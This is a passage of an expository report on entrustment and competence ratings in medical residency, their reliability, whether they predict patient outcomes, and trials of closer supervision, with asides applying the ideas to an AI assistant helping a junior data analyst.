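Competence committees have little time for each trainee. *Investigating the Roles and Impact of Clinical Competency Committees*, a review of 84 studies, covers a group of cancer training programmes whose committees spent about ten minutes on each trainee. An internal medicine programme cut its discussions from 25 minutes to nine by having members read the records and propose ratings beforehand. In one survey, 94% of committee heads had no protected time for the work. Members of a Canadian paediatric committee found the formal records inadequate and relied on personal impressions, anecdotes and hearsay.

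One surgical programme in the review collected evidence specifically to help its committee decide whether first-year residents could take calls from home, with nobody beside them. Nurses sent the residents practice pages, as if from the ward, and the residents also sat written and oral examinations. The committee cleared all the residents.

Ratings were scarce when American surgeons piloted EPAs between 2018 and 2020. The American Board of Surgery counted 6,236 ratings for 1,115 residents, an average of 5.6 each, spread over five activities. Researchers later analysed 1,765 summative decisions made by committees at 28 of the programmes. The committees had recorded moderate or high confidence in 72.5% of them.

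| Committee's confidence | Mean number of ratings behind the decision |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| Slight | 1.9 |
| Moderate | 2.9 |
| High | 4.1 |

Committees felt surer when they had more ratings, and this pattern held for all but one phase of the activities after the researchers allowed for differences between programmes. The committees could still have been wrong when they felt sure. Even for their most confident decisions, they had only about four short ratings on average, although members may also have known the residents personally.

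### The work of collecting it

Four ratings for one activity add up, because the Board now has 18 activities, most residents are on several of them at once, and every rating takes an attending's time. Nel and Thoma (2026), in *Simplifying EPA Assessment in the Workplace*, warn that the load threatens competency-based training, because doctors will keep taking part only if the benefits seem worth it. American surgical programmes began these assessments nationally in July 2023, ahead of requirements for residents who apply to the Board in 2028 (*Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement*, 2025).

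Programmes often leave it to residents to ask for ratings. On its *American Board of Surgery* page, Stanford Medicine tells surgical residents to complete two EPA assessments and two operating-room assessments a week, and warns that the programme won't approach attendings for them. *Motivations for Entrustable Professional Activity Assessment* reports that Canadian residents said they sought ratings mainly because their programme required them. They also complained of extra work and of people gaming the system for higher scores. A resident who asks for a rating only after a good case will look better to the committee than their usual work warrants.

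Automatic prompts help with both problems. *EHR-Driven Delivery of EPA Assessments Significantly Improves Participation* (2024) compares 21 surgical programmes that used the same assessment software. At five of them, the software took the operating schedule from the hospital's electronic health record, sent the attending and resident a form for each relevant case, and followed up with reminders. At the other 16, somebody had to start each form by hand. The five programmes with prompts produced 82% of the 4,187 assessments, or roughly 690 per programme, compared with 47 per programme at the other 16.

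Some of the gap may come from the programmes themselves, since they weren't randomly assigned to the two groups and may have differed in size. But the prompts also have the advantage that the schedule determines the cases instead of the resident. Queen's University in Canada has listed less technical remedies, including setting aside clinical time for attendings to watch residents and telling them which information the committee finds most useful.

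### What an assistant in a chat can know

An AI assistant has a written record of every conversation without anyone filling in a form, but it misses much of what an attending learns by being in the room. The table applies the factors to the junior analyst who brings her database queries to an assistant.

| Factor | What the assistant can tell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can infer it | Queries she writes in the chat and how she explains them |
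| Reliability | Can infer it only over several sessions | Whether she makes the checks she said she would |
| Integrity | Mostly can't know | She says a query is hers, and nothing in the chat confirms it |
| Humility | Can observe part of it | The questions she asks, but not those she keeps to herself |
| Agency | Can observe part of it | She brings a draft, or raises a risk unprompted |
| Task | Can observe its difficulty and infer the stakes | The query itself, and any mention of who will use the figure |
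| Setting | Can't know unless she says | Her deadline, and whether a senior analyst will check the result |
| Relationship | Depends on memory | Earlier sessions |
| The assistant's own leniency | Can't judge from one chat | Its developers could compare many chats |

Kennedy and colleagues' finding about language is encouraging because a chat is mostly language. An analyst who asks whether a join could count some orders twice shows that she understands the main danger. But wording can mislead. Someone writing quickly in a second language may look less able than she is, and someone whose messages another AI has polished may look more able. Kleijer and colleagues would call it bias if the assistant chose a level on such grounds, since spelling has little to do with skill at queries.

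Requests for help are also harder to interpret when they go to an assistant. A resident who calls the attending at night risks some credibility, so the call usually means that she needs help. An analyst risks almost nothing by asking an assistant, so she may ask sooner. That is good for the company's figures, but a request for a finished query could mean that she is stuck or only that she wants to save time. Her silence is even less informative, because she may have asked a colleague or sent off a wrong number without noticing. If the assistant reported her questions to her manager, or gave her less help because she asked often, she would have the same reasons as the residents to hide what she doesn't know.

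An assistant without memory between sessions is always in the position of an emergency physician supervising an unfamiliar resident, with only first impressions and perhaps an unverified claim such as "I'm a data analyst". With memory, it could build grounded trust, but its record of a user would go out of date. If it kept the user at the same level anyway, it would be repeating the surgeons' rule for a resident with no new ratings. Memory can also be unfair to someone who started badly. Some jurisdictions stop medical schools from passing information about students from one placement to the next, so that new supervisors don't start out prejudiced.

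The assistant also misses whatever she does elsewhere. She might write ten good queries a week by herself and bring only the eleventh, the one she can't write. The assistant would then see only her failures and underestimate her, whereas a committee may overestimate a resident who asks for ratings only after good cases. The assistant may also never learn how the work turned out. If finance finds a mistake in her figure a week later, she will probably get the correction by email.

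Pasted work causes the opposite error. She might paste in a query that a senior analyst wrote and ask whether it looks right. If the assistant assumes the query is hers, it may withdraw help even though she couldn't have written any of it. The assistant can't tell from the text who wrote a query, whereas an attending can see who is operating.

Kleijer and colleagues list four sources of evidence for a summative decision, which are watching trainees, following them over time, having structured conversations with them, and examining the results of their work. Of these, conversation is best suited to a chat. The assistant could ask the user what the query would do with an order shipped in two parcels. A good answer would suggest that she understands the query, whoever wrote it. She could still get the answer from a colleague or a second assistant before replying, which a resident can't easily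 do with the attending standing nearby. The question also takes her time, so it is worth asking only if her answer would change how much help she gets.

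## Do entrustment and competence ratings predict performance?

Ratings of trainees can mislead in three ways. Attendings may disagree about the same resident. They may agree but misjudge how well she works. Or they may judge her work correctly during training, but their ratings may poorly predict how her patients fare once she practises alone. Researchers have studied disagreement far more than patients' outcomes, and most studies of outcomes use milestones, which rate competencies, instead of entrustment ratings.

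### How much of a rating is about the resident

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analysed 45,526 entrustment ratings from 35 ear, nose and throat programmes across Taiwan. Over nearly four years, 448 faculty members rated 466 residents on a five-level scale. The researchers estimated how much each of several sources contributed to the variation in ratings.

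Differences between residents accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings. Another 11% came from how strict or lenient attendings were in general, and 10% from attendings rating particular residents higher or lower than their usual habits would predict. The largest share, 40%, was specific to the single encounter, including the patient, the day and error. Attendings gave ratings about a third of a level lower in complicated cases, but adjusting for complexity barely reduced the unexplained share.

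So a single rating reveals rather little about the resident. Averaging several helps, and the usual measure of how much is a dependability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

dependability = variance between residents ÷ (variance between residents + error variance)

Error shrinks as a programme averages ratings over more raters, activities and settings. For example, the variance from differences in raters' strictness is divided by the number of raters. In Taiwan, the variance between residents was 0.32. With ten ratings from three attendings, covering three activities and two settings, the error variance falls to about 0.17. The total variance is then 0.49, which gives a reliability of 0.32 ÷ 0.49, or 0.65.

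| Ratings | Attendings | Dependability | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 87 (the median resident) | 9 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

The number of attendings strongly affects how dependable the ratings are. If one attending gives all the ratings, that attending's strictness and personal view of the resident never average out. On the Taiwanese figures, dependability can't rise above about 0.56 in that case, however many ratings the attending gives. American surgical committees based their most confident decisions on about four ratings. If American surgeons vary as the Taiwanese specialists do, four ratings from four different attendings would have a dependability of roughly 0.6.

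Even these figures may make the ratings look better than they are. The residents ranged from beginners to people about to finish, so part of the variance between them is seniority, which a committee can look up. The coefficients would probably be lower for residents in the same year, who are harder to tell apart.

Estimates from elsewhere differ so much that no single number of ratings can serve as a standard. In *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, Lister, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) found that five ratings from five assessors were enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 for medical students in Minnesota. They attribute this to specially trained faculty and a simplified scale. But the estimate is based on 72 students and one activity, taking a history and examining the patient. They also cite an earlier analysis of several medical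 schools in which the number needed ranged from three to more than 560. Even at five ratings per activity, a student would need 65 ratings to cover all 13 activities, and students collected about 25 each in their eight weeks.

A coefficient can also be high because trainers rate every activity from one general opinion of the resident. Li, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities*, attributed 78.5% of the variation to differences between residents in a Beijing paediatric programme. That is far above the Taiwanese figure and the 18% between nurses in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*, which covers respiratory nursing. The Beijing study had only 37 residents, and the trainers looked back over a whole rotation and rated 15 activities on one form, typically in under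 two and a half minutes. A trainer working at that speed could easily rate from a general opinion, and the ratings would then look very consistent without containing much information about any one activity.

### Consistent raters can be wrong

*A pilot study of the generalizability of preclinical entrustment* measured the consistency of entrustment ratings separately from their accuracy. Faculty members rated medical students outside the workplace, and the researchers compared these ratings with checklist scores from the students' encounters with standardised patients, who are people trained to play a patient. Ratings were more consistent when faculty did not know the students, with a dependability of 0.75, compared with 0.27 when they did. But ratings by faculty who knew the students correlated more strongly with the checklist scores, at 0.44, compared with 0.16 for faculty who did not,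 a correlation that could have been due to chance.

Perhaps the strangers all responded to the same surface features, such as a confident manner, while people who knew a student each drew on different past experiences with that student. The study is a small pilot and can't settle this, but it does show why a programme shouldn't choose raters by how well they agree.

Research on observation gives reasons to expect such errors. *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills* (Kogan, Hatala and colleagues, 2017) reports that assessors often feel able to judge a trainee within minutes, and that a first impression can affect what they later remember. Assessors also compare trainees with whoever they saw before. They often rate skills they haven't watched, for example by inferring how well a student examines patients from how well the student presents a case afterwards.

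Trainees and supervisors disagree too, but their ratings are usually close. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, they gave the same rating on a nine-point scale in 32% of cases and were within a point of each other in 66%. Supervisors' ratings averaged 0.7 points higher and clustered at nine, the top of the scale.

The clearest evidence on gender comes from surgery. The American Board of Surgery's *EPA Annotated Bibliography* summarises a 2022 study by Padilla and colleagues in which faculty gave male and female residents similar entrustment levels, but the women rated themselves lower than the men rated themselves, by the equivalent of nearly a full year of training. The similar average ratings from faculty are reassuring, but they would rule out bias only if the men and women performed equally well, and the summary mentions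 no independent measure of performance.

### Ratings against other measures of skill

People often argue that entrustment ratings are valid because senior trainees get higher ones. *Learning from experience*, a review of early studies at several institutions, found this pattern. The pattern is weak evidence, because attendings usually know a resident's year and may rate accordingly. A 2025 study by Kasmirski and colleagues, also on the American Board of Surgery's list, found that most faculty gave different ratings to residents in the same year of training. The Board takes this as a sign that faculty aren't simply rating by year. That is plausible, but noise in single ratings would also produce some of this spread.

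A better check compares the rating with something else the trainee did. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers 4,217 forms on 353 American medical students. On each form, a preceptor (a supervising clinician) scored the student's clinical skills and then stated how much supervision the student should have with the next patient. When each student's ratings were averaged over the whole year, the correlations between the two sets were 0.70 to 0.77. Within single placements the correlations were lower, down to about 0.4 in obstetrics and gynaecology.

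Those correlations are strong, but the same preceptor gave both ratings on the same form, so liking a student could have raised both. The correlations show that preceptors' trust follows their own opinion of a student's skill, but not whether that opinion is right. The levels also separated students poorly in the middle of the scale, where most decisions fell. Among students whose written notes preceptors wanted to double-check in full, 41% had skill ratings of "approaching advanced" or "advanced".

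*Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* (Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues, 2026) used a more independent measure. The participants were 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat critically ill neurological patients at five American hospitals. Supervisors first rated how much supervision each person needed. Each participant then managed two simulated cases alone, with a manikin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. One case was a brain haemorrhage complicated by septic shock, and the other was a head injury in which the patient's airway began to fail. Raters watched recordings and marked 43 actions as done or not done.

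Physicians' ratings correlated with the checklist scores (0.57), so physicians tended to trust the people who did better. Seventeen participants were also rated by a senior nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Those ratings had almost no correlation with the scores (−0.02), though a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship. For airway management, physicians gave a median rating of 3, while the other supervisors gave 5.

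The physicians' result needs some discounting. The people who marked the films belonged to the research team and had also given entrustment ratings, so they weren't blind to their own opinions of the participants. The physicians' ratings also correlated more strongly with months of experience (0.85) than with performance. They may partly have been rating time served, though experience may well make people better, and two scenarios are a noisy test.

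Visser, Musonda and colleagues (2026) raise a different worry in *Perceived consequences of Entrustable Professional Activities implementation on the clinical skills development*, based on their experience of training family doctors in South Africa. They think a trainee can perform satisfactorily at work while particular clinical skills weaken, and they want programmes to combine EPAs with other kinds of assessment. Their article is a reflection with no comparison group, but the worry is plausible because colleagues and routines can cover for a missing skill.

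### What happens to patients afterwards

Four studies have followed American doctors from their milestone ratings into practice in enough detail to compare.

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in the care of hospital patients. They cared for older people insured by Medicare, the US public programme, during 455,120 hospital stays. The analysis compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between their patients. It used two end-of-training measures, milestone ratings and scores on the national certification examination in internal medicine.

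Milestone ratings predicted none of the outcomes. The seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher among patients of highly rated doctors than among patients of low-rated doctors, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher). Ratings of medical knowledge did not predict the outcomes either. But patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores had a death rate 8.0% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (interval from 3.1% to 13.0% lower), and were 9.3% less likely to be back in hospital within a week.

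About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the 8% relative difference amounts to nearly three deaths per thousand admissions. After 30 days, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5% and the difference in readmissions had disappeared. The high scorers also asked specialists for advice slightly more often, so knowing more and asking for help can go together.

The intervals for ratings and examination scores overlap slightly, so Gray and colleagues haven't quite shown that examinations predict deaths better than ratings do. But the interval for the ratings excludes a benefit as large as 8%.

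Ratings also did not predict patient outcomes in a study of 701 general surgery residents. Researchers compared the residents' final-year milestone ratings with Medicare records of 12,400 common, high-risk operations from their first two years of practice. Complications followed 23% of operations by surgeons rated proficient and 22% of operations by those rated not yet proficient. Severe complications (9%) and deaths (5%) were equally common in both groups. Ratings of technical skill alone did not predict outcomes either.

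The first positive result for complications came from vascular surgery. In *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) followed 327 recent graduates who had performed 4,213 repairs of aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery) from inside the blood vessel. Major complications followed 9.5% of the repairs. Experts had picked 15 of the 31 vascular milestones as relevant to this operation, and the researchers averaged each surgeon's ratings on those 15. They then tested whether surgeons rated above their programme's average had fewer complications.

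Whether ratings predicted performance depended on how generously the programme rated people overall. The odds ratios below compare the odds of a major complication for surgeons whose ratings differ by one point, so a ratio under 1 means the higher-rated surgeon had lower odds.

| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
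| 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.65 to 1.29 |
| 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.77 to 2.00 |

Halving the odds of a major complication would be a large effect, but only the top row is statistically clear, and three quarters of programmes had averages of 3.77 or more. A one-point gap between two residents of the same programme is also unusually wide. For a more ordinary gap of a third of a point, the odds in the top row would fall by about 20%. All four rows come from one fitted equation, so they aren't separate findings. The typical surgeon contributed only eight operations.

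The fourth study, *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025), linked ratings of doctors' professionalism and communication to 87,885 patient surveys. The surveys covered 1,349 doctors in family medicine, internal medicine, and obstetrics and gynaecology during their first year of practice. Doctors with communication ratings of 3.5 or more got the best possible overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for doctors rated lower. The higher-rated doctors did better on all six questions, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

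These gaps look small partly because most patients rate their doctor highly. On the four questions about how the doctor behaved, such as whether the doctor listened carefully, the gaps equaled about 15 places in a national ranking of 100. The researchers adjusted for whether patients found the receptionists courteous, to remove the effect of a pleasant clinic. The main weakness is selection, because fewer than 3% of the 51,147 trainees with ratings worked somewhere that used the survey and collected enough responses.

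The ACGME, which runs the milestones, says in *Study Links Higher Milestones Ratings to Better Patient Experience* (2025) that its own researchers co-wrote the study and that linking the ratings to clinical outcomes needs more research.

### Why the link is so weak

One explanation is that programmes give nearly everyone similar marks by the end. The milestones set level 4, "ready for unsupervised practice", as a goal for graduates, and Chen, Mylod and colleagues suggest that some programme directors mistake it for a requirement. *The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (2024) offers some support. It found that the ratings of 278 surgeons in three states were well spread midway through their fourth year but bunched together at the final assessment. The ratings that best predicted deaths and serious complications came from 12 to 18 months before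 graduation. Even so, surgeons with worse outcomes had averaged only slightly lower on one measure of patient care than those with better outcomes (2.86 against 3.04). The researchers also searched 120 features of the ratings, and a search that wide in a sample this small will turn up some patterns by chance.

Bunching might explain the null result among hospitalists, because Gray and colleagues used ratings from the end of training. It explains the null result in general surgery less well, because the main analysis there used ratings from six months before graduation. The vascular and patient experience studies also used ratings from that point, and they found associations.

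Programmes also use the scale differently. Average vascular ratings ran from 2.99 at one institution to 4.97 at another, so a 4 could mark one of the best residents in one place and one of the weakest in another. Pooling such ratings would hide a real difference between residents. Both positive studies accounted for this. Smith and colleagues measured each surgeon against the programme's average, and the patient experience study adjusted for it. Differences in scale use seem to be the best-supported explanation, but an incomplete one, because comparing residents within their own programme showed no clear link between ratings and performance in vascular programmes with average or generous ratings. Smith and colleagues suspect that the stricter programmes guarded against grade inflation and used more of the scale, but they didn't test this.

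A third possibility is that the weakest trainees never reach practice, leaving too little difference among the rest for any rating to detect. This is probably partly true, but programmes fail few people, as Carraccio and colleagues complained. The examination results are more direct evidence against it. The hospitalists with high and low scores had all finished training and worked in the same hospitals with the same kinds of patients. If doctors who finish training were too alike to tell apart, or if teamwork hid the differences between them, examination scores shouldn't have predicted deaths either.

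Unreliability alone can't explain a weak or missing correlation between ratings and performance. By a standard result in measurement theory, random error in a rating multiplies its correlation with an accurately measured outcome by the square root of the rating's reliability. For a reliability of 0.65, that factor is about 0.8, so a strong correlation would shrink by about 20% but still be visible.

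Whether ratings predict performance may depend as much on what was rated as on how well it was rated. Ratings of communication were associated with patients' opinions of communication, and the vascular study used milestones that experts had matched to a single operation. An average of everything a doctor does is a poor match for whether an elderly patient dies within a week. This also favours EPAs in principle, because each covers a particular piece of work.

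### The missing evidence on EPA ratings

None of the four studies used entrustment ratings. *Association of ACGME Milestones With Other Performance Measures in General Surgery* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 445 correlations from 16 studies. Milestone ratings had an average correlation of 0.59 with EPA ratings and 0.39 with the examination that surgical residents sit during training. Their average correlation with patients' outcomes was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

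EPA ratings could still predict outcomes even if milestone ratings don't. With a correlation of 0.59, about two thirds of the variation in EPA ratings is not shared with milestone ratings, and that part may or may not be related to outcomes. Some of the overlap exists because committees consult EPA ratings when they set milestone ratings.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether these ratings predict performance. The American Board of Surgery lists 17 items of research on its EPAs, the latest from April 2026, and none compares residents' EPA ratings with what later happened to their patients. Sandhu, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Entrustable Professional Activities Among US Surgical Specialties*, name patient outcomes as one of five areas for future study. In October 2026 the Taiwanese researchers, who have one of the largest sets of EPA ratings, still listed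 later clinical performance as something to examine.

The wider literature has the same gap. Fernandes, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *Entrustable professional activities in medical education*, reviewed 478 studies published up to March 2025. Only 61 mentioned any effort to validate the assessment tools, and ten were randomised trials. The research gap reported most often in these studies was the effect of introducing EPAs. Medical schools and residency programmes have widely adopted the method because it makes sense and studies show that supervisors can use it.

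### Impressions and tests at the analyst's desk

An assistant that has worked with the junior analyst for a month has something like a supervisor's rating of her. It has seen many of her queries, but it helped with most of them, and it is only one rater. The Taiwanese figures describe doctors and won't apply to software, but the reasoning behind them does. If the assistant overrates people who use technical vocabulary, it will overrate her in every session, and more sessions won't correct the error. An assistant without memory is more like the faculty who didn't know their students, and it might misjudge her in the same way every day.

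A test that she takes without help avoids some of this. Her employer could set up a small practice database in which three of 20 orders went out in two parcels, and ask her for the total revenue. If she joins the orders to the deliveries carelessly, she will count those three orders twice and her total will be too high. The right total is worked out in advance, so how fluent she sounds doesn't affect the result. But a single problem, like a single rating, is a small sample. She would need to try several, with different traps, before the results meant much.

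The hospitalist study provides only limited support for testing. Its examination was a long, standardised test of doctors who had finished training, and a higher score may partly reflect diligence or general ability. A test also shows what the analyst can do when she is trying, but not whether she checks her joins late in the day when finance is waiting. For some parts of the job, other people's opinions may be better evidence, as they were for doctors' communication. For example, the sales team will know whether she asks what they mean by an "active customer", which a test on a practice database can't show.

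The assistant could ask an analyst how confident she is. Harrison and colleagues found that participants' ratings of themselves agreed fairly well with their physicians' ratings, so her answer would be somewhat informative. But if analysts resemble the surgical residents, women will rate themselves lower than equally capable men do, and an assistant that relied on self-ratings would keep checking the women's work for longer.

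Ordinary work can supply some of the same evidence as a formal test. If the analyst writes a full draft before the assistant comments, and the assistant keeps that draft separate from the corrected version, the drafts show how she performs unaided. They contain real queries about real tables and take little extra time. This evidence is less controlled than tests on the practice database, since nobody knows the right answer beforehand and the assistant may miss the same mistake she did.

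## Does closer supervision protect patients?

If patients fared equally well under close and distant supervision, they would lose little when an attending misjudged a resident. Researchers have tested whether they do in randomised trials on a medical ward and in an intensive care unit. They have also compared far larger numbers of surgical records, but the attendings in those operations chose how closely to supervise, which makes the results harder to interpret.

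### An attending on the morning round

On a teaching ward, residents visit their patients every morning and plan the day's care. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, tested whether patients were safer when the attending physician joined these rounds. Over nine months, 22 attendings each spent one period joining rounds on patients already in hospital and another staying away but remaining available, in random order. Because every attending did both, differences between strict and relaxed attendings could not explain the result.

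Physician's Weekly's *Effects of increased inpatient attending physician supervision* adds that each period lasted two weeks, and that attendings who skipped the round examined those patients alone and discussed them with the team. The hospital was Massachusetts General, according to Syfrah (2017), a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry. Nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs for possible errors. Four doctors who did not know how closely the attending had supervised then classified each possible error, counting both near misses and preventable harm.

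The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days, a patient-day being one patient's day in hospital. Interns, in the table below, are first-year residents.

| Measure | Attending stayed away | Attending joined the round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patient-days (95% confidence interval) | 107.6 (85.8 to 133.7) | 91.1 (76.9 to 104.0) |
| Minutes interns spoke | 64 | 55 |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
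| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |

Patients had about 15% fewer errors when the attending joined the round, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). Finn told Physician's Weekly that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ.

The extra supervision may still have prevented some errors. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts its true effect between 35% fewer errors and 11% more. The trial had a good chance of a clear result only if attendings prevented about a third of all errors, which is a lot to expect from joining one round a day. The trial was also far too small to detect a plausible change in deaths.

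The two kinds of supervision were fairly similar, too. Attendings saw new patients with the residents in both periods, and doctors make many of the main decisions about a patient at that first meeting. The trial took place at a single hospital whose programme already emphasised autonomy, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Residents there may have coped unusually well without the attending. The researchers registered the trial only after it had ended, so the registry entry isn't evidence that they chose their measures in advance.

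The effects on residents were clearer. Rounds took the same time either way, but interns spoke for nine minutes less when the attending was there, and both interns and senior residents felt less autonomous. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they took part, but they knew which rounds they had joined, and the error counts don't clearly support their ratings.

Residents sometimes welcome more attention from attendings. *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* describes an experiment at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, a public hospital in Los Angeles County. The hospital split some ward teams so that each attending had two or three residents instead of five. Residents on the smaller teams rated their education and quality of life higher. Patients' outcomes did not differ, although the smaller teams had only 184 patients. The extra attendings gave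 residents more teaching time, while those in Finn's trial joined a discussion that the residents would otherwise have led.

### A specialist in the unit all night

A mistake in intensive care can kill within hours, so closer supervision might matter more there. *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) studied a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital for a year. Three residents covered every night. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) stayed in the unit with them from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the daytime intensivists were available by phone from home.

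The 1,598 patients left the unit at almost the same rate under both arrangements (rate ratio 0.98, interval 0.88 to 1.09), and the trial was large enough to detect a 20% difference. When an intensivist was present on a patient's first night, 19% of patients died in the unit, compared with 18% when one was not.

The result for deaths is less certain than for length of stay. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, Kerlin and colleagues could not rule out anything from a 10% reduction in deaths to a 28% increase with a night intensivist. In a unit where 18% of patients die, a 10% reduction would save about 18 lives for every 1,000 patients. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that night intensivists might save a few patients, but too few for a trial of this size to detect.

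They also looked separately at the months from July, when American hospitals take in new residents. The intensivist made no clear difference to length of stay in those months either. Patients discharged from the unit were 42% less likely to return to it within two days, but the interval ran from 90% less likely to more than three times as likely, so this is very weak evidence either way.

In both arrangements, residents had to discuss every new admission and emergency with an intensivist or a fellow (a doctor in further specialist training) within an hour. On nights without an intensivist in the unit, residents typically made about two calls to intensivists at home and about two to fellows. The trial therefore compared a supervisor in the unit with a supervisor on the phone. It provides no evidence about residents who have nobody to ask or don't ask.

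Most of the residents who answered a survey liked having the intensivist there and said they still had appropriate autonomy. Finn's residents reported nearly the opposite. Perhaps residents welcome supervision more in the middle of the night than on a routine round. But only 45% of the residents replied to the survey, and Kerlin and colleagues admit that they worded the questions positively.

Night-time intensivists might help more at other hospitals, because the Pennsylvania unit already had intensivists during the day. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study of 49 units in which night-time intensivists were associated with lower death rates, but only in units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that a larger study found no clear benefit in any type of unit.

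### Better procedure, but not clearly better health

Across the health professions, supervision has changed how staff work more reliably than it has improved patients' health or experience of care. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, reviewed 17 studies. Supervised staff followed recommended care more closely in 12 of the 14 studies that measured this. Patients' health improved in three of the six studies that measured it, and their experience of care improved in none of the three that measured it.

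One of the studies was about patients with an injured spleen, some of whom can safely avoid an operation. Directly supervised residents had four times the odds of following the protocol for selecting patients who could avoid one. Following a sound protocol should help patients, but a study needs many of them to show the benefit.

In all three studies where patients' health improved, supervisors went over the work with staff afterwards. Two of these involved mental health professionals and the third involved teams that had resuscitated children. The only study of direct supervision that measured patients' health, in 300 outpatients, found no effect. These are too few studies to conclude that going over work afterwards is better than watching it, especially as most of the 17 studies in the review were not randomised.

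Snowdon and colleagues did not count deaths or complications, which an earlier review had covered. That review concluded that supervision was associated with less harm in risky, invasive procedures such as surgery.

van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, found 43 studies that compared residents' patients with those of fully trained doctors. In 31 of them the patients did about equally well, though residents often took longer to operate. Most of these residents had supervision, and two studies found worse results for residents without it. Many of the studies were small, so the lack of a significant difference often means little.

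Three of the 43 studies found that patients did worse under the fully trained doctors. Van der Leeuw and colleagues think the most likely reason is that these doctors took the harder cases.

### Why unsupervised residents can appear safer

A much larger example of the same problem comes from British hospitals, where a consultant is the equivalent of an attending. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, Goh, Png and colleagues (2026) followed 24,523 patients aged 60 or over for four months after surgery for a broken hip. Residents performed 11,365 of the operations, and in 3,056 of those no consultant was in the operating theatre.

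The table compares residents who had a consultant in the theatre with those who did not. A hazard ratio below 1 means patients had the event at a lower rate when no consultant was present, after adjustment for differences such as age, other illnesses and fracture type.

| Within four months | Consultant in theatre | No consultant | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another operation | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.61 (0.44 to 0.84) |
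| Acute kidney injury | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.42 (0.30 to 0.57) |
| Chest infection | 11.2% | 6.7% | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.86) |
| Death | 12.9% | 11.5% | 1.01 (0.88 to 1.16) |

Confounding by indication is a better explanation for these figures than harm from supervision. Supervisors give more help in the cases they expect to be harder. Those cases then turn out worse, which makes the help look like the cause. The figures are therefore weak evidence that hospitals could nearly halve repeat operations by having consultants leave the room.

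Patients whose surgeon had a consultant in the theatre were more likely than the others to have kidney failure already (9.3% compared with 6.1%), to have a severe, life-threatening illness, and to have a displaced fracture of the neck of the thigh bone (66% compared with 49%).

Goh and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and most of the gaps remained. But it is hard to see how a consultant's presence in the theatre could more than double a patient's risk of kidney injury. More probably, the supervised patients were frailer in ways the hospitals did not record, so the adjustment could not account for it. If so, the same unrecorded differences could explain the repeat operations.

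Consultants also choose which residents operate alone. Goh and colleagues assume that these residents had already shown they could, and that a consultant would stay with a beginner. Comparing supervised with unsupervised operations therefore mixes the effect of the consultant's presence with differences in the patients and the surgeons.

The researchers conclude that residents can safely operate alone if their cases are chosen appropriately. The figures support this in the sense that the patients whom consultants left to residents did not do noticeably badly. But the figures don't show how those patients would have done with a consultant in the room, let alone that other patients could do without one.

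Hospitals in other countries sort patients in a similar way. In *Resident autonomy in orthopedic trauma*, a study of surgery for broken thigh bones, specialists treated the more complex injuries, so the researchers had to match the patients before comparing results.

### American veterans' operations

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. Its surgical database records whether the attending scrubbed, meaning washed and gowned to take part in the operation. An attending who hasn't scrubbed can watch and advise but can't take over immediately.

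In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022) used this database to check whether patients were harmed when residents operated without a scrubbed attending. They found 138,750 such operations from July 2004 to September 2019 and matched nearly all of them to similar operations in which the attending had scrubbed alongside the resident.

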